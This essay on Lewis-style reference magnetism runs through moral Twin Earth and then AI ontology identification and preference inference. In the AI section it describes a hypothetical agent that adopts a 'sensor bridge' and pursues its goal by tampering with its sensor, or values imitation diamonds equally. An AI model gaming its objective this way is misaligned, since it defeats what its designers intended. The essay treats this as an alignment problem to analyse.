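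Sider bases his view on an account of what makes a question objective. Whether an apple-flavoured cocktail in a V-shaped glass is a martini does not seem to be an objective question, even if linguists could establish that English speakers use "martini" for such drinks. We could easily have used the word more strictly, and it would have done the same job. But not every alternative meaning makes a question less objective. Suppose that Mars contains a single atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. People who used "lithium" to mean lithium-minus would say that Mars has none, but whether Mars has lithium is still not a matter of choice. Sider explains this by arguing that lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium. On his account, a true sentence fails to be objective only if it would be false on an alternative meaning that does the same job and is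 at least as natural.

Sider can therefore reply that shmought is much less natural than ought, because it is defined in terms of shmatural properties, and that its existence does not make it a matter of choice what scientists ought to do. The same reply works against shmeference. Dasgupta could then define "shmobjective" by replacing "natural" with "shmatural" in Sider's account, and point out that what scientists ought to do is not shmobjective. Sider answers that this changes the subject, since the question was about objectivity.

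The reply is consistent, but it assumes that naturalness matters to objectivity, which nobody who shares Dasgupta's doubts has reason to grant. Sider accepts this. He aims only to show that realists can resist the argument on their own assumptions, and says he is not trying to persuade even the undecided. Dasgupta agrees that we should theorise in natural terms, but explains this by facts about human beings. If he is right, natural properties could still act as reference magnets, but the constraint on interpretation would depend partly on facts about us.

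### Causes

If no one can justify magnetism to a doubter, we should ask how well other constraints can rule out deviant interpretations without it. The best-known alternative is causal and requires a word to stand for whatever regularly causes our use of it. "Cat" then cannot stand for cherries. The arithmetical interpretation fails too, because numbers do not cause anything. In a universe that repeats itself, "London" names our London rather than a distant duplicate, because the duplicate has had no effect on us.

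Lewis preferred to put causes into the descriptions that speakers associate with a word. "London", for example, might stand for the city at the start of the chain of uses that led to ours. This lets causal connections matter where speakers' descriptions mention them, and still lets us name things that have not affected us, such as next year's first hurricane. But causal descriptions alone do not answer Putnam, because a shuffled interpretation changes the meaning of "causes" too. Causes have to constrain reference directly, as they constrain the content of mental states in Lewis's theory of mind.

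Even a direct causal constraint leaves many deviant interpretations open. Sider points out that it seems unable to exclude quus, or deviant meanings for "set" and "everything". Physicists can also have words for properties that things had only at the Big Bang, or that nothing has ever had, so no instances near us could cause our use of the words. And in Quine's example, whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai", so do its undetached parts.

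Grue is even harder for a causal theory to exclude, because every emerald that has caused anyone to say "green" was both green and grue. The causal theorist must say that the emerald's greenness caused the utterance and its grueness did not. This seems right, but Lewis would explain it by saying that greenness is more natural. Sider likewise suspects that a causal theory may need a distinction between natural and unnatural properties to say what causes what.

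### Convention and charity

Schwarz thinks that convention and charity can explain nearly everything that naturalness was meant to explain. In one of his examples, a language has only three sentences, "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining". A magnetist who starts from the total theory has almost nothing to constrain the interpretation, since the theory might consist of just "it's snowing". Convention easily gives the right result, because people try to utter each sentence only in a certain kind of weather and expect others to do the same. It also excludes the arithmetical interpretation, because people check the weather before uttering these sentences, which would be irrelevant if the sentences were about numbers.

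Schwarz also explains the cases that seem to support magnetism. Suppose people once called whales "fish" and were wrong, because "fish" stood for a biological kind that excludes whales. Magnetists say the word stood for that kind because the kind is natural. Schwarz suggests instead that speakers used the word to mean something like "member of the most natural class that contains these animals". Everyone who knows the word then knows that it favors a natural class, and we can expect this only in words of that sort. "Bachelor" is not one of them, so nobody could discover that a man was not really a bachelor because he lacked some hidden feature that typical bachelors share. This account fits Sider's contrast between "mass" and "amulet" without any external constraint on meaning.

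Shuffled interpretations remain, because they do not change the truth conditions of sentences, and there is no convention of meaning London by "London". Schwarz does not think this matters. On his reading of Lewis, the values a grammar assigns to words are tools for calculating what sentences mean. Some grammars assign "London" a set of sets, and others give it no value of its own. If two grammars give the same results for every sentence, he sees no further question about which is the real one. This is close to Field's position, and it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that facts about reference explain something.

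Convention also fails to fix the meanings of sentences too long for anyone to use. In 1992, Lewis proposed that the sentences we use determine the rules, and the most natural rules determine what the other sentences mean. Schwarz asks how bad it would be to leave those meanings indeterminate. We would reject a grammar on which every unusably long sentence means that God is great, but perhaps only because its extra clause about long sentences is useless, rather than because it is false. If we want a determinate answer, he suggests taking the grammar that is simplest to state in English.

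Quus belongs partly in this category. If the threshold is high enough, plus and quus differ only over sums too long for anyone to write down. But people also accept short general statements, such as "adding one to either number always adds one to the total". That statement is false of quus unless the interpreter also restricts "always" to numbers below the threshold. Convention alone does not obviously rule out that combination, so Schwarz must either accept the indeterminacy or rely on a preference for simple rules.

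### The most reasonable interpretation

Williams later developed a theory that keeps natural properties as magnets but derives their magnetism from something else. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021) summarises his 2020 book of the same name, which builds up representation in three layers.

The bottom layer consists of perception and intentional movement. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and a given bend represents a certain temperature because the strip's function is to bend that way at that temperature. Williams thinks our perceptual states represent things in roughly this way. Beliefs need a different treatment, because a woman may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow and be wrong although nothing in her is malfunctioning. Beliefs and desires therefore form a second layer, and public language, which gets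 its content from them by convention, forms a third.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz gives the main principle of the second layer. To a first approximation, the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that best rationalises a person's dispositions to act, given her perceptual evidence. The principle does not require language, and in *Book Symposium* Pautz applies it to Sally, a prelinguistic ancestor of ours whom a time traveller tries to interpret.

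How much the principle excludes depends on what counts as rational. In the 2015 Imperfect Cognitions interview *The Nature of Representation*, Williams noted that "wild and crazy" interpretations, such as one on which Mary expects and wants kangaroo soup, can also make sense of someone's actions in the light of her evidence. But the theory in the book also uses facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies. Nothing Mary has seen justifies a belief in kangaroo soup, so this interpretation makes her less rational and the principle excludes it.

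Williams derives magnetism in a similar way, using assumptions about how human minds work. As on Weatherson's reading of Lewis, it is more reasonable to expect green emeralds than grue ones, so the better interpretation assigns greenness to a person's concept. If it is also more reasonable to continue a series of sums with plus than with quus, Jones means plus. The arithmetical interpretation is also worse, because seeing rain does not justify beliefs about an unrelated class of numbers.

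The theory still allows some strange desires if its only norms are the ones Williams lists in his summary, which concern beliefs given evidence and actions given beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary has the sensible probabilities, 0.99 that the soup stays soup and 0.01 that it becomes a kangaroo, but she is indifferent to ordinary soup, with a score of 0, and values the kangaroo at 890. The desirability of ordering is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 890 = 8.9, as before. Her beliefs are justified and her order is reasonable, but she orders only for the small chance of a kangaroo. To exclude such desires, the theory also needs facts about what it is reasonable to want, which Lewis included in his principles of charity.

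The theory's drawback is that Williams takes facts about justification as basic, in addition to the physical facts. Lewis hoped to do without such an addition. The theory also faces a version of Dasgupta's question, which is why it is reasonable to expect green emeralds rather than grue ones. If the answer is that green is more natural, it still assumes that naturalness has the value Dasgupta questioned. If the answer depends on how human beings think, different properties may act as magnets for other creatures. Williams allows that interpreting an alien might require an account of alien rationality, which we do not have.

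Williams's theory also leaves open whether the properties that make beliefs reasonable are the ones that physicists discover. Lewis gave his ranking of properties many roles, and Dorr and Hawthorne recommend approaching disputes about naturalness by asking how many of those roles any one ranking can fill. On Williams's theory, the ranking that guides reasonable prediction could determine meaning even if a different ranking described the basic structure of the world.

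Siantonas (2023) replaces reasonableness with knowledge, so that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which they are best disposed to know things. This directly excludes Mary's belief in kangaroo soup, since the belief is false and so cannot be knowledge. But it does not seem to exclude her secret hope for a kangaroo, because she can know just as much about soup whatever she wants from it.

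## Whether moral and evaluative words have natural referents

Naturalness would have to play a larger role in fixing the reference of moral words than it does for "green" or "plus". English speakers mostly agree about which things are green, so naturalness has to settle only what their use of the word leaves open. People judge acts right or wrong by very different standards, yet they seem to be arguing about the same thing. If natural properties explain this, a moral word must be able to refer to a natural property even when many of its speakers' judgments count against that interpretation.

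### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons (1992) used a thought experiment in *Troubles on moral twin earth* to attack one kind of moral realism. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that the experiment targets the view that moral facts are objective natural facts, combined with a causal theory of how moral words refer. Richard Boyd, for instance, held that "good" refers to the property that causally regulates people's use of the word.

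On Putnam's Twin Earth, "water" refers to a different liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "water contains hydrogen" and a local who denies it may both be right. Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet where "right" and "wrong" guide choice and criticism as they do on Earth, but a different property regulates their use. People from the two planets seem to disagree about right and wrong, but the causal theory implies that they talk past each other, as the visitor and the local do about water.

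Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, describes two communities. The people of Utilitas blame anyone who passes up the option that would produce the most pleasure. The people of Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way they could not will as a general law. The Kantopians say it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save many lives, and the people of Utilitas say it is not. If "wrong" stands for a different property in each place, both claims can be true.

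Some realists accept that result and deny that the communities disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) defends against them the ordinary intuition that the communities do disagree. *Moral Kombat* argues that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for analytic naturalists, who think the meaning of a moral word determines which natural property it stands for.

The intuition may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Clarke-Doane (2026) points out in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual* that two such communities could know everything about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill the one. The case supports a shared referent only if the communities disagree about a fact as well as about what to do.

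### How a magnet could unite the communities

Magnetists can explain how people with different moral standards can still be talking about the same property. Suppose that each community accepts 1,000 moral sentences, and that 300 of them would be false if its word "wrong" stood for the other community's property. As before, let each false sentence count for w connectives. In Utilitas, "wrong" then stands for the Kantian property only if that property's definition is shorter than the hedonic one's by more than 300w connectives. If it is, "wrong" stands for the Kantian property in Kantopia too, since there that property has the shorter definition and also fits better. Both communities would then be talking about the same property, and 300 of the moral sentences accepted in Utilitas would be false.

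If the hedonic definition is shorter by more than 300w, both communities refer to the hedonic property and the Kantopians are mistaken. If neither definition is that much shorter, each community refers to its own property, and the causal theorist's problem returns. Magnetism therefore can't solve this problem if it only breaks ties. One candidate has to be so much more natural than its rivals that both communities refer to it even when nearly a third of what people say counts against it.

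Definitions in terms of particles seem unlikely to provide such a gap. A physical definition of violating Kant's rule would have to cover agents, intentions and willing something as a law, and nobody knows how long such a definition would be. Two proposals avoid the difficulty by changing the measure.

Mark van Roojen suggested in 2006 that naturalness is relative to a discipline. The most natural kinds for physics may not be the most natural for biology, so a word used in moral inquiry could be drawn to whatever is most natural for that inquiry. This requires that ethics have its own ranking of naturalness and that Utilitas and Kantopia both be engaged in ethics. Schroeter and Schroeter (2013), in *Normative realism*, object that being engaged in a discipline seems to be partly a matter of what one is thinking about. Lewis wanted to explain what people think about, so his explanation could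 not assume which discipline they are engaged in.

In their 2016 paper, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson kept a single ranking of properties by naturalness but placed more of them at the top. They hold that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and that moral theory is a serious science. This goes further than Schaffer's proposal about geology and biology, because it assumes that ethics also discovers objective similarities and that permissibility is one of them.

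Schroeter and Schroeter had already pointed out that if conventional morality, preference satisfaction and human flourishing are all natural too, naturalness does not determine which of them a moral word refers to. Williams turns this difficulty into a counterexample. Imagine a community of egoists who use "wrong" to assign blame and think that an act is wrong when it fails to maximise the agent's self-interest. Suppose that maximising self-interest is a basic property in economics or psychology. It is then as natural as permissibility and fits the egoists' use better. On this kind of proposal, their word "wrong" therefore refers to failing to maximise self-interest, so what they say about it is true and they do not disagree with us.

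Utilitas may be such a community. Psychologists might well treat pleasure as basic, and "no alternative produces more pleasure" is easy to define in terms of it. On any measure of naturalness, that property could hardly be so much less natural than the Kantian one that people in Utilitas would refer to the Kantian one instead. Dunaway and McPherson can deny that any particular rival belongs to a serious science, but Williams needs only one that does.

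Dunaway accepts a limit of this kind in a later chapter, *Magnetism and Practical Terms*. People who apply "right" to the wrong things still refer to rightness if the property that better fits their use is not natural. But if another morally relevant property is as natural as rightness, some speakers may refer to that property instead. This position is consistent, but it means that magnetism is most effective at securing reference to rightness when a community's standards are unsystematic, whereas these thought experiments describe communities with very systematic standards.

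### When pleasure is simpler than goodness

The preference that would unite Utilitas and Kantopia can also give "right" a meaning that none of its users would accept. Most people care about pleasure, but also about promises, consent, fairness and honesty. They might judge it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend even if breaking it would produce slightly more pleasure. A definition of "right" that respects all these judgments will be long. The definition "produces at least as much pleasure as any alternative" is much shorter and agrees with the long one in many everyday cases.

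An invented example shows how simplicity of definition can compete with fit to accepted moral judgments. Suppose the hedonic definition takes 1,000 connectives in a psychological vocabulary, and the complex one takes 6,000. The community accepts 1,000 carefully considered moral judgments. Of these, 300 are false on the hedonic meaning and 10 are false on the complex meaning.

| Connectives per false sentence | Total for the hedonic meaning | Total for the complex meaning | Better meaning |
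|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 | 6,000 + 100 = 6,100 | hedonic |
| 20 | 1,000 + 6,000 = 7,000 | 6,000 + 200 = 6,200 | complex |
| 50 | 1,000 + 15,000 = 16,000 | 6,000 + 500 = 6,500 | complex |

The complex meaning is 5,000 connectives longer and makes 290 fewer sentences false, so it is the better interpretation if a false sentence counts for more than 5,000 ÷ 290, or about 17.2, connectives. If 10 and 20 connectives per false sentence are both acceptable rates, "right" is indeterminate between the two meanings.

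The result also depends on the vocabulary used in the definitions. If writing both definitions in terms of particles makes them a thousand times longer, the gap grows to five million connectives and the threshold to about 17,200. At a rate of 20 or 50, the hedonic meaning now wins, even though nobody's moral judgments have changed. The sentence "it was right to break the promise" would then be true partly because promises take so long to define in physical terms, which is a bad reason even if hedonism is correct. If moral theory has its own perfectly natural properties and rightness is one of them, the complex meaning needs no definition and wins whatever the rate.

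The threshold also depends on whether we count the number of false judgments or their percentage. If we count the number, and the community accepts ten times as many judgments in the same proportions, the threshold falls from 17.2 to 1.7. People could then keep a complex meaning just by talking about morality more. Counting the percentage would avoid this odd result, but then no amount of careful discussion could keep the complex meaning once its definition was long enough.

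Raising the rate protects complex values, but it also makes it harder for the moral words of communities with different standards to refer to the same property. Magnetists can have both results only if the correct moral standard is itself the most natural of the nearby candidates, as Dunaway and McPherson suppose. Anyone who thinks that what matters is irreducibly complicated has reason to worry about this, and the same worry applies to choosing a bridge for an AI's values by its length.

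On Sider's weaker version of magnetism, if "right" is an everyday word like "amulet", it does not come to mean maximising pleasure just because that property is more natural. But then naturalness cannot ensure that people in Utilitas and Kantopia mean the same thing by "right". If "right" is more like "mass", people who use it should be willing to give up many careful judgments about what is right once they learn which property is basic. Some utilitarians are willing, but many other people are not.

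### Moral properties that no science studies

Many moral realists are non-naturalists, who do not think that science could discover what goodness is. They hold that goodness is a simple property of its own kind, that it has no causal effects, and that people know about it without observation. "Natural" here means, roughly, belonging to the subject matter of the sciences, so a non-natural property can still mark an objective similarity, which is what makes a property natural in Lewis's sense. To avoid confusion, philosophers often use "elite" for Lewis's sense.

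Suikkanen (2017) argues in *Non-Naturalism and Reference* that non-naturalists can use magnetism too, but not with Lewis's measure of naturalness. Non-naturalists generally accept that two things cannot differ in goodness unless they also differ in some natural respect. If D₁, D₂ and so on are complete descriptions of the natural properties of every possible good thing, then necessarily a thing is good if and only if it is D₁ or D₂ or one of the others. Any moral theory that is true of goodness is equally true of this enormous disjunction, so non-naturalists need to explain why "good" stands for the simple property instead.

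Lewis could not ask whether "good" refers to goodness or to the disjunction of physical conditions that has the same instances, because he identified a property with a class of possible things. Non-naturalists need to distinguish properties more finely than he did. They also need a reason to rank goodness above the disjunction. The length of a physical definition cannot provide one, because a simple non-natural property has no analysis in physical terms, and the only physical formula that picks out its instances is the disjunction itself.

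Suikkanen therefore treats degrees of eliteness as basic facts about how much things resemble each other. A just distribution of the world's resources and a woman helping her aunt with the shopping have little in common except that both are good. If goodness is a simple way in which they are alike, it is perfectly elite, and the disjunction is not. The same reasoning excludes a moral counterpart of grue, such as being good inside our light cone (the region that light signals can connect with us) and cruel outside it.

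The property of maximising pleasure is harder to rule out as a referent, because it is not a long disjunction. Suikkanen expects it to be less elite than electric charge, and so less elite than simple goodness, but admits that non-naturalists, who get the right answer by assuming from the start that goodness is as basic as charge, need to explain how to make the comparison.

That assumption creates a new problem. If rightness and goodness are equally elite, eliteness cannot explain why "good" does not stand for rightness. Suikkanen's solution uses platitudes that connect moral words, such as "the best option is the right option" and "rights impose duties". Together the platitudes place each word in a network, and "good" must stand for a property whose relations to the other moral properties match the word's place. This works only if no two places are interchangeable, because otherwise two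 moral words could swap referents, as "i" and "−i" can. It also requires "impose" and the other connecting words to keep their ordinary meanings, so naturalness is still needed to rule out deviant interpretations of those words.

If goodness is perfectly elite, it might also attract other words. Suikkanen considers whether "red" could stand for a non-natural property, and replies that we could not then tell by looking whether something was red. This is a good reason to reject the interpretation, but it appeals to what speakers can know, as Siantonas's theory does, and not to eliteness.

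### Letting the practical role decide

Williams explains Moral Twin Earth by what the concept of wrongness does, without requiring wrongness itself to be natural in either sense. Suppose that judging an act to be W always makes a woman blame the person who did it, unless she thinks there was an excuse, and that judging an act not to be W stops her from blaming the person. Williams argues that W must then stand for wrongness, whatever she thinks wrongness consists in.

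The argument uses his theory that the correct interpretation makes a person most responsive to good reasons for what she believes, feels and does. In the example, Kant is assumed to be right that an act is wrong when it violates his rule. The woman is a convinced utilitarian who learns that Harry cheated in an exam, judges this to be W, and blames him. If W stood for failing to maximise pleasure, she would be blaming people directly for something that does not by itself deserve blame. If it stood for something narrower than wrongness, such as deceiving others out of self-interest, her blame would make sense, but withholding blame from acts she judges not to be W would not, since an act can be free of such deception and still deserve blame. Blaming and withholding blame in this way are both reasonable only if W stands for wrongness.

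On Williams's theory, an interpretation should make her reasonable, and she can reach a false moral theory reasonably, by considering cases and arguing with people she trusts. Her mistake therefore gives no reason to interpret W as meaning "fails to maximise pleasure", even though that would make more of her beliefs true.

Naturalness keeps a more limited role. If it is more reasonable to generalise about natural properties, then naturalness helps determine what a concept refers to when someone uses it to generalise from experience. It does not do this for every concept. For example, a person who understands "grue" but refuses to make predictions with it would be less reasonable if her concept stood for a property well suited to prediction.

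This theory does not weigh the length of a definition against its fit with usage, so the short definition of pleasure does not make it a better candidate referent than a more complex value. The theory depends instead on moral premises about what people should be blamed for. The argument works equally well if utilitarianism is true, in which case the Kantopians have been talking about pleasure all along. Williams explains how people with opposed standards can be talking about the same thing, but his explanation does not help them find out who is right. He also assumes that the relevant reasons apply to everyone, whatever their aims. If Boyd and Peter Railton are right that moral reasons depend on aims, the argument applies only to people who share the relevant aim.

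A concept that leads someone to blame people does not always refer to wrongness. Williams describes Suzy, who blames people for acts she judges to be W. She also has a basic disposition, which no argument could remove, to infer that an act is W whenever it fails to maximise pleasure. Interpreting W as wrongness would make her blame reasonable, while interpreting it as failure to maximise pleasure would make her inferences reasonable. Williams sees no principled way to choose between the two, and accepts that Suzy's concept does not definitely stand for wrongness. An alien whose depraved moral code leads him to blame people for kindness might be a similar case, depending on whether his upbringing makes his moral beliefs reasonable.

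### Communities with rival concepts

In his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Matti Eklund asked whether two communities could have words with the same normative role but different extensions. McPherson, in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, explains this role as what a word does in deliberation and in criticising other people, as opposed to people's grounds for applying it. If the role fixes the referent, two such communities are impossible, with some exceptions. If reference magnetism fixes it, they are possible wherever the communities use their words too differently for a single property to be the best candidate for both.

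Suppose there are such communities, and call the other community's word "ought*". Perhaps we ought to kill one person to save five, but we ought* not to. We might say that we ought to do what we ought to do, but it is equally true that we ought* to do what we ought* to do. Eklund asks what could make one of these concepts the right one to use. The word "right" doesn't seem to help, since each community has its own version of it too.

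Eklund argues that a concept is not better just because it stands for a more natural property. In Eklund's example, one community enjoys only food that contains a certain chemical element, so its word "tasty" stands for a more natural property than another community's does. This would not show that the first community had better taste.

Clarke-Doane argues more generally that naturalness has no bearing on what to do unless it is itself a normative matter. If it is, the other community can have its own counterpart, natural*, and "ought*" may stand for the most natural* property. Dasgupta made the same move against Sider. Clarke-Doane can accept Sider's reply about objectivity, and even that magnetism fixes what "ought" refers to, because his question is whether to do what we ought to do or what we ought* to do. He thinks only a decision could answer that question, not any further fact.

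A realist might reply that deciding what to do is the same thing as working out what one ought to do, so there is no further question. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settles the question" describes a factual relation, that relation has a rival too, and if it expresses a commitment, then the commitment ends deliberation, not a fact. McPherson offers a more limited defence of realism, arguing that realists who think the world itself favours some ways of acting need not also hold that a word's practical role fixes its referent. Timothy Williamson accepts that the rival communities may talk about different properties, since both can still express truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. On his view, each property must be natural enough for its community's word to pick it out, but the two need not be equally natural.

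## Choosing the shortest bridge for an AI's values

Chemists kept using the word "carbon" after physicists discovered that atoms have nuclei, and hardly anyone had to ask what it now referred to. An artificial agent may find such a change harder. If programmers define its goal in terms of one world model and the agent then adopts another, something has to determine what those terms refer to in the new model. AI researchers call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the things and properties that a model contains. The problem resembles interpreting a language, because many bridges, or ways of translating between the two models, can fit everything the agent has done so far.

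### Carbon atoms that turn out to have parts

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), gives a well-known example in its entry *Ontology identification problem*. An agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, measured as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's world model is a list of atoms that gives each atom's atomic number, which is 6 for carbon, and the atoms it is bonded to. The goal program then counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

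Now the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no entries marked 6. People find it obvious that the old model's carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons, but nothing in the program implies this. Arbital describes what might happen without a bridge. If the agent can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of the nuclear experiments is an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world that contains the computer, and would not value diamonds made of protons and neutrons.

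The obvious bridge also settles questions that the old goal left open, such as whether carbon-14 counts towards the total. An atom of carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who replaces "person" with a description of brain regions and mental abilities has implicitly decided whether chimpanzees are included, so choosing a bridge can be a moral decision.

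According to Arbital, an agent will probably run into the problem when it finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about, long before it discovers new physics. Programmers may also know exactly what diamonds are without knowing how a model represents them.

A commenter on the entry objected that the difficulty comes from writing the goal by hand. If an agent had learned what a diamond is from experience, the same learning process could revise the concept when the agent's theory of physics changed. This is a good reason not to write goals by hand. But the learning process still has to select one concept from all those that fit the agent's experience, which is the problem Lewis thought naturalness could solve.

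### Matching the predictions of two models

De Blanc proposed a method for building the bridge automatically. In his setting, a world model has a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model to a new state with certain probabilities, and that state determines how likely each sensor reading is. The agent's possible actions and sensor readings stay the same when its model changes, because they belong to its body.

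A bridge φ translates each state of the new model into probabilities for the states of the old one. If U(r) is the value of an old state r, then

value of a new state s = the sum, over all old states r, of φ(r | s) × U(r).

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the opposite direction. One can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. The outcome should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps that minimize the total.

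He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new corridor's middle location about equally between the old corridor's two middle locations. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other location has a value of 0, as one would hope.

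The search also found several worse maps that no small change could improve. More searching can get past those, but it can't resolve symmetries. De Blanc requires the bridge to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. Suppose the agent's actions were "step forward" and "turn round", and it could sense only whether there was a wall ahead. Swapping east and west throughout the corridor would then leave every prediction the same. A bridge that matches the old east end with the new east end would score as well as one that matches it with the new west end. If the goal was to stand at the east end, the two bridges would send the agent in opposite directions. The tie is like the one between i and −i, and only a further fact, such as a window at one end, could break it.

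De Blanc's method can also fail to distinguish a real diamond from a fake. Suppose the old model has one state in which the sensor reports a diamond, and the new model has two, one with a diamond and one with a perfect imitation. If the two new states lead to the same readings whatever the agent does, the best map sends both to the old diamond state, and the agent values the imitation as much as the diamond. The method judges maps only by how well they fit and has no counterpart to eligibility.

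### Length plus mismatch

Few writers on AI alignment use Lewis's theory directly. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* comes close to his question by treating examples as a way of pointing at something. The AI should look for the thing, and not at the finger. The following rule is one that a reference magnetist could propose, not an established method. Choose the bridge with the lowest

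cost = length of the bridge in bits + mismatch with the record in bits.

The record, a list of cases that people have already classified as diamond or not diamond, corresponds to use. The basic terms of the new world model, such as "proton", correspond to perfectly natural properties, and the code in which the bridge is written corresponds to the canonical language. Mismatch is the number of bits needed to correct the bridge's mistakes about the record. If the record has 1,024 cases, each mistake adds 10 bits, because specifying one of 1,024 cases takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Lewis left it vague how to weigh fit against eligibility, but here the size of the record sets the weighting.

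Kripke's objection to simplicity is weaker here. He argued that a preference for simple hypotheses cannot create a fact about what Jones meant, but an agent's designer can assume that the programmers wanted something definite and use simplicity only as evidence of what it was. The rule then depends on the empirical assumption that the things people want have fairly short definitions in the AI's model, which is plausible for diamonds but much less so for fairness.

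This example compares three bridges for "diamond", with invented lengths. "Six protons" stands for the usual definition of diamond, with carbon atoms identified as nuclei that have six protons, and takes 40 bits. "Six protons except in unobserved regions" takes 70 bits, and an agent that used it would not care whether there were diamonds where nobody looked. "Whatever makes the sensor report diamond" takes 25 bits. The table shows the total number of bits for each bridge as people add to the record imitations that fooled the sensor, correctly labelled as not diamond.

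| Bridge | No imitations | One imitation | Two imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six protons | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Six protons except in unobserved regions | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Whatever makes the sensor report diamond | 25 | 35 | 45 |

The rule excludes the grue-like bridge about unobserved regions. No observation could count against that bridge, but it is 30 bits longer than "six protons". If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, as in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the bridge starts out about a billion times less probable.

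If the record contains no imitations, however, the rule selects the sensor bridge. An agent with this bridge could achieve its goal by tampering with the sensor instead of making diamonds. The rule rejects the sensor bridge only when its mistakes add a penalty of more than 15 bits, which here requires two imitations. The kind of examples in the record matters more than the number, because even a million ordinary diamonds and lumps of coal would not count against the sensor bridge if the sensor classified them correctly.

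Other short bridges can then take its place. Suppose a jeweller identified the two imitations with a better instrument. "Whatever makes the jeweller's instrument report diamond" might take 30 bits, and it fits the whole record until that instrument misidentifies something too. The last bridge in this series is "whatever the people who labelled the record would call diamond". It fits every label by definition, including the mistaken ones. If it takes 35 bits, no further labels can cause "six protons" to be chosen.

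The figures also depend on the model. If the agent learns that protons consist of quarks and has to define them, "six protons" might grow from 40 bits to 60, while the sensor bridge stays at 25 because the agent's sensor has not changed. The gap is then 35 bits, which takes four imitations to close. A different code could change the lengths by a constant larger than any of these gaps.

Carbon-14 shows a different weakness. "Six protons" is shorter than "six protons and six neutrons", so carbon-14 counts as carbon unless the record contains cases that exclude it. This hardly matters for diamonds. But if the agent has to find a bridge for "person", the rule could decide whether chimpanzees count by comparing the lengths of two descriptions of brains, and a difference in length is no reason to include or exclude them.

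### Preferences as simple as any

Researchers had already found that simplicity could fail in a related task, inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined an observer who knows a person's entire policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. The observer wants to divide the policy into a reward function R, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if p(R) is that policy.

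Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. A preference for short descriptions may not pick out the right pair of planner and reward function, since some very simple pairs are plainly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such pairs, which are applied below to Mary, who ordered the mushroom soup.

| Planner | Reward function | What Mary would be like |
|---|---|---|
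| Does what Mary does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Mary does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Mary does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does the worst thing |

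These pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. A description of any compatible pair also describes Mary's policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. The shortest pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few simple instructions, so it can't be much longer than that description. Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, and that the instruction to apply the planner and the instructions in each table pair add at most 100 bits each. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the pairs in the table take at most 1,000,100. The correct pair can be at most 200 bits shorter than these.

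Armstrong and Mindermann also show that simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. If we take the correct pair for Mary, reverse the sign of every reward, and replace her planner with one that reverses the signs again before planning, the two reversals cancel and the policy stays the same. On this interpretation, Mary wants the opposite of what she really wants and systematically fails to get it. An AI that tried to help her on this basis would do as much harm as it could.

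The reversed pair is like a shuffled interpretation, since we describe it by starting from the correct pair and adding something. The n + 1 argument therefore gives a small reason to prefer the correct pair. That argument does not apply to the pairs in the table, because their descriptions do not mention Mary's real preferences. They are like the interpretation about numbers, which came from a recipe that ignored ordinary meanings.

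Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. One reason is that a reasonable pair has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational. The proof doesn't require the conjecture, but it does depend on the programming language. Some contrived language describes the correct pair with a single symbol, so they restrict their claim to languages that can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly.

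They concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. They pointed to a method, under review at the time, that first assumes people usually choose what is better for them but make random mistakes, and then adjusts this model of their planning to fit the data. The initial assumption about human rationality helps the method infer what people want in a way that a preference for short descriptions could not.

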